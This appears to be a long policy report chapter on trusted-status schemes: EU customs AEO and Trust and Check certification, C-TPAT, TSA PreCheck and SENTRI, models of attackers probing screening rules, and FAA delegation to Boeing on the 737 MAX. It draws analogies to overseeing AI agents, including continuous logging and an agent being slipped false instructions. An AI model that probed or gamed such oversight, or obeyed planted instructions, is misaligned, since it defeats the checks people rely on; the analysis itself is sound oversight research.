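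Old findings can also become outdated when the law changes. The EU introduced new criteria in 2016 and gave member states until May 2019 to reassess all 14,707 existing certificates in full. One country fully reassessed only 40% of its certificates and checked the rest against some of the criteria. Some traders therefore kept their status without anyone verifying that they still qualified.

Nobody has reliable figures on how often customs revokes the status. The law requires member states to enter every reassessment, suspension and revocation in a shared database, but they do so inconsistently. In *The Authorised Economic Operators* (2023), its formal reply to the audit, the European Commission acknowledges the problem and says it has checked the quality of the data since 2021. Without reliable figures, it is hard to tell whether a certified trader has much reason to fear losing its status.

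A 2019 action plan by the Commission and the member states listed another concern, that customs inspected certified traders too little or not at all. The plan set no clear deadlines, and some of its measures had not begun when the auditors finished their work. In the two-group model, when the audit rate in the light group is close to zero, the threat of losing even a very valuable certificate is useless, because customs hardly ever finds the violation that would end it.

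### Uneven benefits

The law entitles certified traders to fewer physical and document checks, except where customs sees a particular risk in the goods. If customs does select a shipment, the trader should receive notice before the goods arrive, get priority for the inspection and be able to request that it take place elsewhere, such as at the trader's own warehouse. But in the European Court of Auditors' survey of certified traders, only 60% had noticed fewer checks, 49% said they had received advance notice and 35% said they had received priority.

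Part of the reason is that the officials who grant the status are rarely those who choose shipments for inspection. In the five countries, the two departments seldom had a formal working relationship, and the risk-management systems did not always give certified traders a lower risk score. One country halved checks on all certified traders, while another considered the status only selectively. Some countries gave benefits only to firms in certain roles, such as importers or recipients of the goods, although the law makes no such distinction.

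Uneven benefits also weaken deterrence. The country that halved its checks also halved the expected fine, so a trader that cares only about money is as well deterred as before only if losing the certificate would cost it at least as much as the fine. The certificate may not be worth that much to a trader that has not noticed fewer inspections.

Traders still seem to value the status. The Commission's reply cites a forthcoming study in which a large majority of certified traders said the benefits outweighed the costs. In the auditors' survey, satisfaction was highest for easier access to simplified procedures, at 74%, compared with 61% to 63% for fewer checks. Simpler paperwork makes a certificate worth keeping without reducing the chance of catching a violation, so a regulator could offer more of it while keeping the minimum inspection rate high.

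Advance notice is riskier because a dishonest trader could use the time to correct a false declaration, whereas an honest one uses it to find its documents. The European Commission says customs may withhold notice where it would jeopardise the inspection. This protects better against traders already under suspicion than against those whose certificates have kept them from being suspected.

The Commission accepted all the auditors' recommendations, with a target date of 2025. It agreed to clarify what counts as a serious or repeated infringement, to improve the measurement of results and to monitor whether traders get their benefits. But it noted that member states are responsible for granting benefits and recording decisions, and that it could not guarantee their results.

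### C-TPAT and benefits before validation

The United States customs service started earlier, launching the Customs-Trade Partnership Against Terrorism (C-TPAT) in November 2001, two months after the September 11 attacks. Members promise to secure their supply chains. In return, customs lowers their shipments' computer-generated risk scores, which makes inspections less likely.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised customs officials in *Cargo Security* (2005) for granting benefits before verifying importers' security. Officials based their decision on each importer's own description of its security and its record of violations. They visited members later to check that the described measures were in place, a step known as validation. After about three years, they had validated roughly a tenth of the members. Officials and the member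 agreed before each visit on which measures it would cover.

An importer could therefore reduce its chance of inspection by describing precautions it had not taken. The check on past violations offered some protection, but a smuggler who had never been caught would pass it. Toffel and Short's doubts about undemanding voluntary programmes also apply here.

In the SAFE Port Act of 2006, Congress divided importers into tiers. Importers awaiting validation can receive only a limited reduction in their risk score, while those that have passed receive larger benefits. The law also calls for validation within a year of certification, where practicable, and again at least every four years. In a 2008 review, the GAO found that customs had strengthened its rules for granting benefits but still had difficulty verifying members' security practices.

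It remains unclear whether members were inspected less. Customs had collected data on examinations and processing times for members and non-members since 2012, in an internal tool called the Dashboard. In *Supply Chain Security* (2017), the GAO judged these data too unreliable to measure the benefits of membership, and concluded that customs could not be sure members had consistently received the advertised benefits. The European and American programmes both gave traders a formal claim to lighter treatment but lacked a dependable record of whether they received it.

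### Do certified traders comply better?

The European Court of Auditors states that certified traders commit far fewer infringements, as the selection argument requires, but gives no rates to support the claim. There seems to be no published study comparing the violation rates of certified and uncertified traders on either side of the Atlantic.

Ordinary inspection records cannot show whether certification reduces errors, because customs officers choose most shipments on suspicion and choose fewer from certified traders. For a fair comparison, customs would need to pick shipments at random from both groups and inspect them equally thoroughly. The firms compared would also need to be similar in size and trade in similar goods, since a large carmaker with its own customs department would probably make fewer errors than a small importer even if neither had a certificate.

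The EU does not collect the data for such a comparison. Its indicators include certified traders' share of trade and the percentage of inspections carried out on them. Member states supply these figures voluntarily, and between 9 and 26 did so, depending on the indicator. The EU has also set no numerical targets for the programme.

The size of the certified tier makes this gap more serious. Suppose certified traders handle 74% of import shipments and break the rules a third as often as other traders, say on 1% of shipments rather than 3%. Every 100 shipments would then include, on average, 0.74 violations by certified traders and 0.78 by the others. Certified traders would commit nearly half of all violations, and an authority that moved almost all its inspectors to the other group would miss most of the violations by certified traders.

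### Abuse, and the separate problem of VAT fraud

The European Court of Auditors documents opportunities for abuse more thoroughly than individual cases. The clearest example is that certified traders committed offences at foreign branches and kept their certificates because the issuing authority did not know. The Court also recalls that its earlier audits of online trade identified the risks that importers would understate the value of cheap parcels in consignments linked to certified traders and misuse the exemption from customs duty for such parcels.

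A later audit found serious fraud risks in simplified import procedures, which are separate from the AEO programme but easy to confuse with it. According to Agence Europe's *Simplified import customs procedures not robust enough to detect VAT fraud*, the auditors reported in March 2025 that member states had serious weaknesses in their controls, particularly against abuse of customs procedure 42 and the import one-stop shop. An importer that uses procedure 42 pays no value added tax (VAT) when the goods enter the EU, because it declares that they are going to a buyer in another member state, where the tax then falls due. Under the one-stop shop, which is for online sales, the seller charges VAT at the time of purchase and pays it later through a periodic return, so customs does not charge it again when the parcel arrives.

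In both procedures, customs does not collect the tax at the border and relies on someone to pay it later. The auditors examined imports in Belgium, France, Ireland, Italy and Slovenia. The Brussels Times' *Europe: Court of Auditors finds simplified customs rules for VAT collection prone to fraud* reports that they found "serious shortcomings" in the controls and significant losses of VAT in their sample. The losses show how a simplification can fail when the authority that waives a check at the border depends on another authority to make one afterwards. They are not evidence of whether certified traders are more or less honest than others, because a trader does not need AEO status to use either procedure.

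### Recognition in other countries

A certificate issued by one EU country should count in all the others. But the auditors found that, of the five countries, only the Netherlands automatically entered other countries' certificates into its customs system. Denmark had to issue a technical number first, Spain required the trader to be registered as a Spanish taxpayer, and Bulgaria did not recognise foreign certificates. The Irish Times reports that traders certified elsewhere had to tell Irish officials about their status to get some of the benefits.

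Recognition also makes each country depend on the others' judgement. Germany alone had issued 7,127 certificates by the end of 2022, more than a third of the total, while Croatia had issued 40. A customs officer in Dublin who waves through a German-certified firm's shipment is relying on an audit that Irish officials did not do, under a definition of serious infringement that may differ from Ireland's. The countries that ignored foreign certificates broke the law, but they also avoided relying on other countries' mistakes.

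The EU has extended this system to other countries through mutual recognition agreements. By the end of 2022 it had signed them with Switzerland, Norway, Japan, Andorra, the United States, China, the United Kingdom, Canada and Moldova. Only holders of the security certificate can benefit. Before an agreement, the Commission compares the other country's law and practice with the EU's, joins that country's officials on visits to traders and checks the rules for exchanging data. All 27 member states must then agree. The agreement with Andorra never took effect because the two sides did not exchange the data.

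The European Court of Auditors found that these entry checks were sound but that the Commission did not systematically monitor how partner countries changed their programmes. The Commission had made some later visits, for example to Norway and Switzerland, and had compared EU security criteria with updated American ones. Between these reviews, a partner could loosen its criteria without the EU noticing in good time. Certified European traders also reported that partner countries sometimes failed to recognise their status.

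### Trust and Check traders

The EU has now added a higher tier, "Trust and Check" status, for traders that pass an audit and give customs access to their electronic systems. EUnews (2026) reports that, in return, customs will inspect their shipments less often and allow them more flexibility in paying duties and taxes. Mondaq's *EU Co-Legislators Agree On UCC Proposal* adds that these traders will be able to release goods into the EU market without customs actively intervening. Ordinary AEO status will remain, partly so that smaller firms can still get a certificate.

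Under the older programme, visits to a certified trader can be three years apart, and between them customs knows the trader mainly through the declarations it files. When a trader gives customs access to its own records of stock and shipments in exchange for lighter inspection, officials can look for discrepancies at any time, such as a declared quantity that does not match what reached the warehouse. Designers of a scheme for AI agents could request continuous logs for the same reason.

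But records only expose a violation if it makes them inconsistent. If a trader and its supplier agree on a false invoice, the same false price will appear in every system that customs can read. If someone hides drugs in a container of furniture, the records will show only furniture. So customs will still need to open some of these traders' containers at random, however much data it receives.

The new rules also try to stop a lenient country from protecting an offender. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a note on the final negotiations in March, describes the compromise. A new EU Customs Authority can verify whether a trader still meets the Trust and Check criteria and recommend that the responsible country suspend or revoke the trader's status. If that country does too little, the Commission can formally request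 that it act by a deadline. The country that granted the status always makes the final decision, a key concern for many governments.

Online sellers face stricter treatment. Under the text agreed in March, a seller that systematically breaks the rules must lose its trusted status, at least temporarily, and pay between 1% and 4% of the value of everything it imported over the previous 12 months. The range rises to between 3% and 6% for a further systematic infringement within six months. These penalties are a much firmer threat than the case-by-case decisions that the auditors found in Denmark, Ireland and Spain. An online seller that applies for Trust and Check status must also have used the import one-stop shop properly for at least two years. The auditors found weak controls on that procedure, so two years without a detected violation may be limited evidence that a seller followed the rules.

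A seller's trusted status could also prevent customs from establishing a systematic infringement. The definition requires customs to carry out a "substantive number" of checks on the seller within one calendar month and find violations in a representative share of them. The Commission has until March 2028 to set the exact numbers. Suppose it requires 50 checks, and a seller imports 10,000 parcels a month. If customs inspects 1% of them, it makes 100 checks, which is enough. If trusted status lowers the rate to 0.4%, customs makes only 40 checks and cannot establish a systematic infringement even if all 40 parcels break the rules. Officials could order more checks after the first few failures, but they would have to do so within the same month. The Commission could avoid this problem by setting a lower number for sellers that customs inspects less often.

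The reform is law, but most of it does not apply yet. All member states' delegations voted for it in a procedure that ended on 3 September 2026, according to the Council of the European Union (2026), and Parliament gave its final approval on 16 September. The European Union's *Regulation* (2026) establishing the new Union Customs Code, number 2026/2108, appeared in the Official Journal on 19 September and entered into force the next day. Most provisions apply 12 months after that, according to Mondaq's *The EU’s Largest Customs Overhaul in Decades is Almost Final* (2026). The March text sets no separate starting date for the Trust and Check rules, so they should apply from September 2027. The existing AEO rules continue until then.

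The EU Customs Authority, based in Lille, should start work in 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches customs overhaul with new data hub and single entry point*. A shared EU Customs Data Hub will open for online sales in July 2028. It will open for other trade in March 2031 on a voluntary basis, and all traders must use it from March 2034. There will be no Trust and Check traders to study at the end of 2026, and it will take some years to learn whether access to a firm's records makes up for inspecting fewer of its goods.

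## Airports and borders: trusted-traveller programmes

Unlike customs programmes for firms, trusted-traveller programmes certify individual people. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has several. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) runs TSA PreCheck, which gives passengers quicker airport security checks. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) runs Global Entry, which speeds up passport and customs checks for people arriving by air, and SENTRI, which gives approved drivers their own lanes at crossings on the Mexican border.

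The case for a trusted-traveller programme at airports depends almost entirely on how well it selects members. A fine or loss of membership will not deter an attacker who expects to die on the plane, so TSA has to keep attackers out of the quicker lane or catch them in it.

### How members qualify and what checks remain

PreCheck applicants give TSA their personal details and fingerprints, which TSA compares with intelligence, law enforcement and immigration records. According to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Allegation of Granting Expedited Screening through TSA Pre® Improperly* (2015), TSA rejects anyone who matches an intelligence record, has a conviction for any of 28 listed offences, or is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. CBP checks SENTRI applicants against criminal, customs, immigration and terrorism databases, takes all ten fingerprints and interviews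 them in person. Global Entry applicants go through a similar check and interview.

As with importers in C-TPAT, a clean record is only thin evidence of disposition. The interview gives officers a little more to go on.

Members still face some screening. In 2015, according to ASIS International's *Precheck Problems*, PreCheck passengers could keep their shoes, belts and jackets on and walk through a metal detector instead of a body scanner. TSA told the inspector general that it also ran unpredictable checks in these lanes. Officers randomly swabbed some passengers' hands for explosives, dog teams worked at 37 airports, and officers trained to spot suspicious behaviour worked at 87.

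CBP can search any SENTRI member's car at the border. After officers seized 19.7 pounds of cocaine from a member, a CBP official in El Paso said that members "are not exempt from inspection", according to San Angelo LIVE!'s *Cartels Coerce Trusted Traveler to Transport 20 Pounds of Cocaine*. Membership is valuable to regular commuters because it can cut a rush-hour wait at San Ysidro, between Tijuana and San Diego, from more than two hours to less than 15 minutes, according to KPBS's *Smugglers Use SENTRI Drivers To Move Drugs Across San Diego Border*. Incentives therefore play a larger part at the border than at the airport.

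### RAND's model

When PreCheck began in 2011, researchers had written a great deal about singling out suspicious passengers but much less about easing checks on trusted ones. Jackson, Chan and LaTourrette (2011) modelled the second approach in *Assessing the Security Benefits of a Trusted Traveler Program*, a working paper from RAND, an American research organisation. The paper had not been formally peer reviewed.

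The model keeps the total screening effort fixed. Whatever effort TSA saves on trusted travellers goes into searching everyone else more thoroughly. If *r* is the effort spent on one traveller, the chance of detecting an attacker is

*P* = 1 − e^(−*r*)

Jackson and colleagues took this curve from search theory, a branch of operations research. It rises steeply at first and then flattens. An 80% chance of detection needs an effort of 1.61. Doubling that effort raises the chance only to 96%, while halving it lowers the chance to 55%. Moving effort from one traveller to another therefore loses more detection than it gains, unless the second traveller is more likely to be an attacker.

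The background check that decides who gets into the trusted lane accepts some attackers and rejects some innocent people. Accepting an attacker does more damage, because rejecting an innocent traveller only leaves TSA with slightly less screening effort to move elsewhere.

Jackson and colleagues also set a minimum of 25% of normal screening for trusted travellers, a figure they call arbitrary. They set a minimum because terrorists might force or trick an honest member into carrying a weapon.

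Suppose that screening detects 80% of attackers when there is no programme. Half the public applies for trusted status. The background check rejects 70% of attackers and 20% of innocent applicants, which puts 40% of the public in the trusted lane. TSA then cuts screening in that lane by 75%, the most that the floor allows. Shifting the saved screening to the other 60% gives each of them 50% more. Detection rises from 80% to 91% in the ordinary lane and falls to 33% in the trusted one.

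If none of the 100 attackers apply, they all go through the ordinary lane and 8.9 succeed. If 25 apply, 7.5 pass the check, and 5.0 of those get through the trusted lane. Another 8.3 get through the ordinary lane, for a total of 13.3. If all 100 apply, 30 pass the check. About 20 of those succeed, along with 6 in the ordinary lane, for a total of 26, which is worse than having no programme.

TSA could limit the damage by cutting screening less. The table gives Jackson and colleagues' calculations of how many attackers get through at the best possible cut when half the public applies. The sizes of the best cuts and the results of a full 75% cut follow from their formula.

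| Share of attackers who apply | Check rejects 70% of attackers: best result | Cut that achieves it | Result with a 75% cut | Check rejects 90% of attackers: best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.9 | 75% | 8.9 | 7.5 |
| A quarter | 13.3 | 75% | 13.3 | 8.9 |
| Half | 16.7 | 50% | 17.6 | 10.4 |
| All | 19.6 | 16% | 26.3 | 13.3 |

The better check in the last column also rejects only 10% of innocent applicants. It helps most when many attackers apply. With the weaker check and every attacker applying, the programme saves almost nothing even at the best level of reduced screening, and cutting screening by more than about a third makes security worse. TSA would not know it was in this position, because no intelligence service can tell it what share of attackers have applied.

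### When the programme makes security worse

The formula implies that any cut in screening lets more attackers through if the share of attackers who hold trusted status is at least as large as the share of the public who hold it. Suppose only 10% of the public applies and the weaker check accepts 8% of all travellers. If half of the attackers apply and 15% of all attackers obtain the status, their share exceeds the public's 8%, and TSA should not reduce screening for anyone.

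A large cut helps only if the gap between the two shares is wider. In the example where half the public applies, a 75% cut does harm once more than 19% of attackers hold trusted status. With the weaker check, that happens when about 64% of attackers apply. The better check never gives trusted status to more than 10% of attackers, so the same cut helps however many of them apply.

Programme designers want many honest applicants and few dishonest ones, but most of what they can do affects both groups. Reducing screening further attracts both the public and attackers. A stricter background check keeps attackers out, but its cost and intrusiveness put honest people off. Jackson and colleagues estimated that 10 to 17 million people would have to enrol for trusted travellers to make half of all trips. In a survey they cite from Pittsburgh's airport, travellers were willing to pay an average of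 $37 a year, well below the $100 or so that even basic checks can cost.

A sound check can also go out of date. A member who was honest when CBP or TSA vetted them might later turn to terrorism. Jackson and colleagues thought that letting members keep trusted status for six months without another check would be a concern if the cut in screening were large. They suggested one or two further checks a year at partly random times, which could double or triple the cost per member. SENTRI membership lasts five years, so the programme's safety depends heavily on what CBP learns between renewals.

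All the inputs in these calculations are assumptions. Jackson and colleagues had no reliable public data on how often checkpoints find weapons, and found no consensus on how well background checks identify dangerous people. They tried baseline detection rates from 40% to 95%. The lower the existing rate, the more attackers the programme could tolerate and still improve security, because extra searching then achieves more. Checkpoints change in jumps, for example when a body scanner replaces a metal detector, so TSA could not adjust screening one percentage point at a time.

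The model still helps show which facts matter. A regulator considering a certified tier needs to know how many bad actors will end up in it compared with honest ones, which depends on who applies as well as on the certifier's error rate.

### Learning the sorting rule

Attackers can also find out how the authority has classified them. *Carnival Booth* (Chakrabarti and Strauss, 2002) argued this about the Computer Assisted Passenger Screening system (CAPS), which American airports had used since 1999. CAPS did the opposite of PreCheck, comparing each passenger with a secret profile of likely terrorists and flagging the closest matches for a thorough search.

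Chakrabarti and Strauss pointed out that keeping the profile secret might not protect anyone, because passengers can tell they have been flagged when an officer unpacks their bags. A terrorist group could send a member on an ordinary flight with no weapon and see whether CAPS flagged them. If it did, the group would try other members until one passed without being flagged, and that person would then carry out the attack.

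Suppose an airport has enough staff to search 8% of passengers thoroughly. If officers choose passengers at random, every attacker has an 8% chance of being searched, however much the group has practised. If CAPS instead picks 6% by profile and officers pick 2% at random, a member of the group who has already passed without a flag has only a 2% chance of being searched, a quarter of the earlier risk, even though the airport searches just as many people.

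A trusted-traveller programme makes this even easier, because it tells applicants whether they have succeeded. In *An Easy Path for Terrorists*, a newspaper article about an early trial at Boston's Logan Airport, the security specialist Schneier (2004) imagined a plotter whose six recruits all apply for a card. Three get one, and the plotter sends those three. Schneier thought random screening was safer than screening by profile alone, and a mixture of the two was better still.

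His example shows a case that RAND's figures leave out. In that model, attackers whom the background check rejects still go through the ordinary lane, where detection has improved. A group planning one attack doesn't need to send its rejected members. If the check rejects 70% of attackers and judges each one independently, a group with six recruits has an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted. If it rejects 90%, the chance is still 47%. After a full cut in screening, an accepted attacker has a 33% chance of being detected, compared with 80% for every attacker before. A certifier's error rate for single applicants can therefore make a scheme look much safer against an organised group than it is.

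### Probing can also discourage an attack

Martonosi and Barnett (2006), in *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?*, replied that a test flight may show a terrorist that an attack is unlikely to succeed. They considered a lone terrorist who will attack only if the chance of success is at least 25%. The system has a 60% chance of selecting this person for a thorough search, which would find the weapon 85% of the time. The basic check that other passengers receive would find it 20% of the time.

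Without a test flight, the terrorist's overall chance of success is

0.60 × 0.15 + 0.40 × 0.80 = 41%

This is above 25%, so the attack goes ahead. After a test flight, the terrorist knows which search to expect. The test flight has a 60% chance of ending in a thorough search, in which case the terrorist gives up, because a 15% chance of success is too low. It has a 40% chance of involving only the basic check, after which an attack succeeds 80% of the time. The overall chance of a successful attack is now 40% × 80%, or 32%, so passengers are safer than they would be without the test flight.

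The result depends on the terrorist being cautious. Someone willing to attack with a 10% chance of success would go ahead after either outcome, and the overall chance would stay at 41%. The result also depends on the terrorist having few recruits to test. With two recruits whom the system classifies independently, the chance that at least one passes is 64%, and the chance of a successful attack rises to 51%.

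Martonosi and Barnett anticipated part of this objection. They doubted that terrorist groups had an unlimited supply of members, and argued that the classifications would not be independent if the intelligence services recognised connections between members. If flagging one recruit led the authorities to flag the others, a larger group would gain less from testing. How well this answers the objection depends on how good the intelligence is, which they could not measure.

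For a terrorist, applying for membership is riskier than taking a test flight, because applicants give their fingerprints and may be interviewed. Jackson and colleagues thought that interviews, checks on applicants' contacts and well-publicised arrests could discourage terrorists from applying. They warned that attackers might then look for another weak point, such as airport jobs, which gave access to secure areas after a modest check.

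Martonosi and Barnett's model also favours better screening for everyone over better sorting. If few passengers face random searches, the chance of stopping an attacker is roughly

*b* + *C* × *d*

where *b* is the detection rate of the basic check, *C* is the chance that the system flags an attacker, and *d* is the extra detection that a thorough search provides. In their example this is 0.20 + 0.60 × 0.65, or 59%. Ten percentage points more on *b* raise the total to 69%. Ten points more on *C* raise it only to 65.5%, because identifying an attacker achieves nothing if the search then misses the weapon. For a certified tier, this is an argument for spending on the inspection floor, which still works when the certifier has made a mistake. Improvements of equal size may not cost the same, however, and the model leaves cost out.

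### Trusted status without an application

An attacker does not need to pass a background check if the authority grants lighter screening without one. On 29 June 2014 a TSA officer at an American airport scanned a traveller's boarding pass and saw that it granted PreCheck screening. The officer recognised the traveller from news coverage as a convicted felon and former member of a domestic terrorist group. The traveller had never applied for PreCheck, and TSA would have rejected an application because the convictions included murder and offences involving explosives.

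After a whistleblower reported the case, the DHS Office of Inspector General found that the traveller, a felon, had qualified through risk assessment rules TSA introduced in October 2013. TSA already compared every passenger's name, date of birth and gender with government watch lists. Under the new rules, it also used such information to give some passengers PreCheck screening for a single flight. The traveller was not on a watch list.

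TSA was trying to expand PreCheck quickly. ASIS International reports that the share of passengers who received some form of expedited screening rose from 9.6% in September 2013 to 50% in November 2014. Some of the growth came from Managed Inclusion, a separate practice in which officers sent ordinary passengers to PreCheck lanes at busy times after checks by dogs, explosive detectors or behaviour officers. The GAO found that TSA had not tested the security of that practice as a whole.

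In RAND's model, wider participation helps because the background check keeps most attackers out of the trusted lane. TSA's rules increased participation without that check. When the agency grants trusted status to travellers who haven't applied, the share of attackers who apply no longer matters, and anyone who is not on a watch list might receive it.

The inspector general recommended that TSA limit PreCheck to people it knew to belong to trusted groups. TSA refused, arguing that intelligence or law enforcement agencies would have put a traveller on a watch list if they had considered the person a danger to aviation. The inspector general replied that absence from a watch list does not make a passenger low-risk, and that TSA's own rules for applicants go further than the watch lists. The inspector general's argument seems better, since TSA was applying two standards for the same lane and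 the lower one required no effort from the passenger. John Roth, then the inspector general, was still criticising the rules in later testimony to Congress, calling their implementation "problematic".

Nothing in the published report suggests that the traveller was planning an attack, and the person still went through a metal detector. It is more worrying that the officer reported a disqualifying fact and the supervisor said to take no further action. Officers could order more screening if they could state a reason, but this one did not feel entitled to overrule the boarding pass when the traveller was behaving normally, so the certificate carried more authority than the officer's own knowledge. TSA accepted a second recommendation, to clarify when officers may send a PreCheck passenger to the ordinary lane, and had already issued guidance in November 2014, according to Homeland Security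 Today's *'Notorious' Convicted Felon Received TSA PreCheck Screening*.

The case also left little evidence. TSA deleted its vetting records within seven days of a completed trip, and nobody filed an incident report. Without the whistleblower, the inspector general might never have learned of it, so we can't tell from this one case how many similar ones there were.

### Honest drivers with drugs in their cars

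Smugglers on the Mexican border allegedly exploited SENTRI without joining it, by hiding drugs in members' cars without their consent. According to an FBI affidavit reported in July 2011 (UPI, 2011), lookouts watched the express lane between Ciudad Juárez and El Paso and picked out drivers who used it every day.

The FBI found that the gang preferred Fords and drivers with regular commutes, according to WVIA (2011). ABA Journal's *Man Convicted in Mexico-US Pot Smuggling Scheme That Ensnared Innocent Drivers* explains that gang members copied the vehicle identification number from the dashboard, and a Texas locksmith used it to make duplicate keys. The gang opened the boot in Mexico, put in duffel bags of marijuana and let the owner drive across the border. After the owner parked in El Paso, others opened the boot with another key and took the bags out.

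The FBI believed that the gang moved hundreds of pounds a week this way, and the scheme worked for at least a year, according to NBC 5 Dallas-Fort Worth's *Pot Smuggled Into U.S. Via Unsuspecting Commuters*. Jesus Chavez, whom the FBI accused of running it with another man, later pleaded guilty to conspiring to import more than 1,000 kilograms of marijuana. The court sentenced him to 20 years in prison and ordered him to pay the victims more than $140,000, according to KVIA's *Man convicted in drug smuggling operation involving unsuspecting border commuters sentenced*.

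CBP had judged these drivers correctly. They had passed background checks and did not intend to smuggle anything. A stricter background check would have accepted them too, and might have made them more useful to the gang. CBP had vetted only the drivers, but their trusted status also meant lighter checks on whatever was in their cars. Someone could similarly exploit an AI agent with a sound disposition by slipping it false instructions.

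Inspections found some of the drugs. Locksmith Ledger's *Law-abiding travelers Duped into Smuggling Drugs Across Border* (2011), a reprint from the Houston Chronicle, reported at least five arrests in El Paso over 15 months and three more in Mexico. Known loads weighed about 110 pounds, so the FBI's estimate of 200 pounds a week would mean more than 90 loads a year. If that estimate is roughly right, inspectors missed most of them.

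Jackson and colleagues hoped that officers might spot a member acting under threat from signs of stress. But a driver who doesn't know there are drugs in the car has no reason to be nervous, as a defence lawyer told the Houston Chronicle. Inspectors can find those drugs only by searching the car, and the SENTRI lane exists to make searches rare.

When inspectors did search pass holders' cars, they blamed the wrong people. One found 112 pounds of marijuana in the car of Ricardo Magallanes, an El Paso student, and a jury convicted him. Judge David Briones doubted the verdict and mentioned it to a colleague, who had just presided over the trial of another pass holder with a Ford. That defendant also had duffel bags of marijuana in the boot and told the same story, but the jury had acquitted. Federal agents then reinvestigated and uncovered the scheme through an informant. The courts threw out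 the American convictions, including those of two people who had pleaded guilty in return for shorter sentences.

Smugglers around San Diego used a quicker method, attaching magnetic containers under cars in Mexico and recovering them after the crossing. Immigration officials told KPBS that they had found 29 cases of drivers unknowingly carrying drugs this way since July 2011, and that six of those drivers had made it past inspectors. The count excludes any load that smugglers collected before anyone noticed. The drivers in a series of cases that began in January 2015 were SENTRI members, but the others may not all have been. In the first case in that series, a driver noticed the containers after crossing and called the police, thinking they might be a bomb. The containers held more than 13 pounds of heroin.

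Windscreen stickers had helped smugglers identify SENTRI members. CBP stopped issuing the stickers in 2013, but many drivers left theirs on. Removing them gives limited protection, because a lookout near the express lane can still see who uses it. The authorities also advised drivers to vary their routes and check under their cars, which makes members responsible for keeping smugglers from exploiting a status that CBP granted.

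These cases make it hard to decide when to revoke membership. If CBP revoked it whenever drugs were found in a member's car, it would punish the smugglers' victims and give other members a reason to keep quiet about a suspicious package. If it accepted every claim that somebody else had planted the drugs, guilty members would make the same claim. The San Diego authorities told drivers to report anything suspicious at once, since a prompt report is better evidence of innocence than a denial after a search. But that advice doesn't help a driver like Magallanes, who first learned of the bags when an inspector opened the boot.

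## Aviation: certification work delegated to Boeing

Customs officers and airport screeners check certified parties less often, but they still do the checking themselves. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some aircraft manufacturers check their own work on its behalf. Under its Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) programme, a unit inside a company such as Boeing makes many of the decisions about whether the company's aircraft meet FAA rules.

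Delegated inspection fails differently from reduced inspection. When customs opens only a few of a trader's containers, it misses most violations, but the officer who inspects those few has no stake in the trader's profits. When a manufacturer does the checking, its staff may find a dangerous flaw and the FAA may still not hear of it.

### How delegation works

A new airliner needs a type certificate for its design and a production certificate for the way the factory builds it. Each finished aircraft then needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it is safe to operate. Boeing has held its authorisation since 2009. It covers work on designs, production, and major repairs and alterations, according to the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*.

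To get a type certificate, a manufacturer has to show that its design meets the rules, and the FAA has to find that it does. Under delegation, the manufacturer's own employees do much of the FAA's part. Certain Boeing employees, known during the 737 MAX project as authorised representatives, run inspections and tests and decide on the FAA's behalf whether a design complies. The FAA should then review their work, concentrating on the greatest risks, and issue the type certificate itself. This account comes from *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

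Boeing employs and pays the representatives. In a review for the 2012 fiscal year, the Transportation Department's inspector general found that ODA had significantly reduced the FAA's role in approving them.

The FAA has delegated certification tasks for more than 50 years, as do aviation authorities in other countries. It delegates because its staff is limited and manufacturers' engineers know their own products well. The FAA meant to delegate low-risk, well-understood work and stay directly involved in anything safety-critical or new. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft.

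In 2013, the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it approved the design, it had delegated 79 of 91 and kept 12. Several investigations concluded that the FAA had delegated work it should have kept. The counts alone don't show this, because they weight trivial and vital tasks equally, and 12 tasks might have been enough if they had included all the safety-critical ones.

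### What the FAA did not know about MCAS

Boeing applied in January 2012 to certify the 737 MAX as a change to an existing design, according to a timeline by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (2020). The original 737 dated from the 1960s. The new version had larger engines in a different position, which affected its stability in some flight conditions. To correct this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor, which measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

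On 29 October 2018, that sensor gave false readings on Lion Air flight 610 from Jakarta. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to bring it back up, and all 189 people on board died in the crash. On 10 March 2019, false readings triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, and another 157 people died. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had taken similar action.

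The Department of Transportation OIG found in February 2021 that the FAA did not completely understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. Neither Boeing nor the FAA had classified MCAS as safety-critical, a classification that would have led the agency to examine it more closely. The FAA planned to keep the risky work for itself, but it depended partly on Boeing to identify that work.

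Boeing had a reason to play down MCAS. At a June 2013 meeting, employees noted that if they emphasised it as a new function, "there may be a greater certification and training impact". They planned to describe it as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing system, and an authorised representative agreed. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure has no evidence that the representative told the FAA about this.

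Four representatives also knew that Boeing had evidence that MCAS could be dangerous, but the committee found no sign that any of them told the FAA. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds.

In 2015, a representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In 2016, a representative raised concerns about faulty sensor data and about whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly. Both problems contributed to the crashes. Boeing did not properly address the 2016 concerns, and the representative did not pass them on to the FAA.

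In March 2016, Boeing's managers approved a redesign that let MCAS move the tail surface further at low speed. Hours later, the company asked the FAA to remove references to MCAS from the flight crew manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the Lion Air crash. The committee could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps.

Boeing was only partly responsible for the FAA's ignorance of the changes to MCAS, because information within the agency did not reach the staff who needed it. Boeing did not submit certification documents on the changes, according to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020). But Courthouse News reports that FAA employees involved in flight tests knew about the changes, while the agency's certification engineers and the staff who approved pilot training told the inspector general that they did not.

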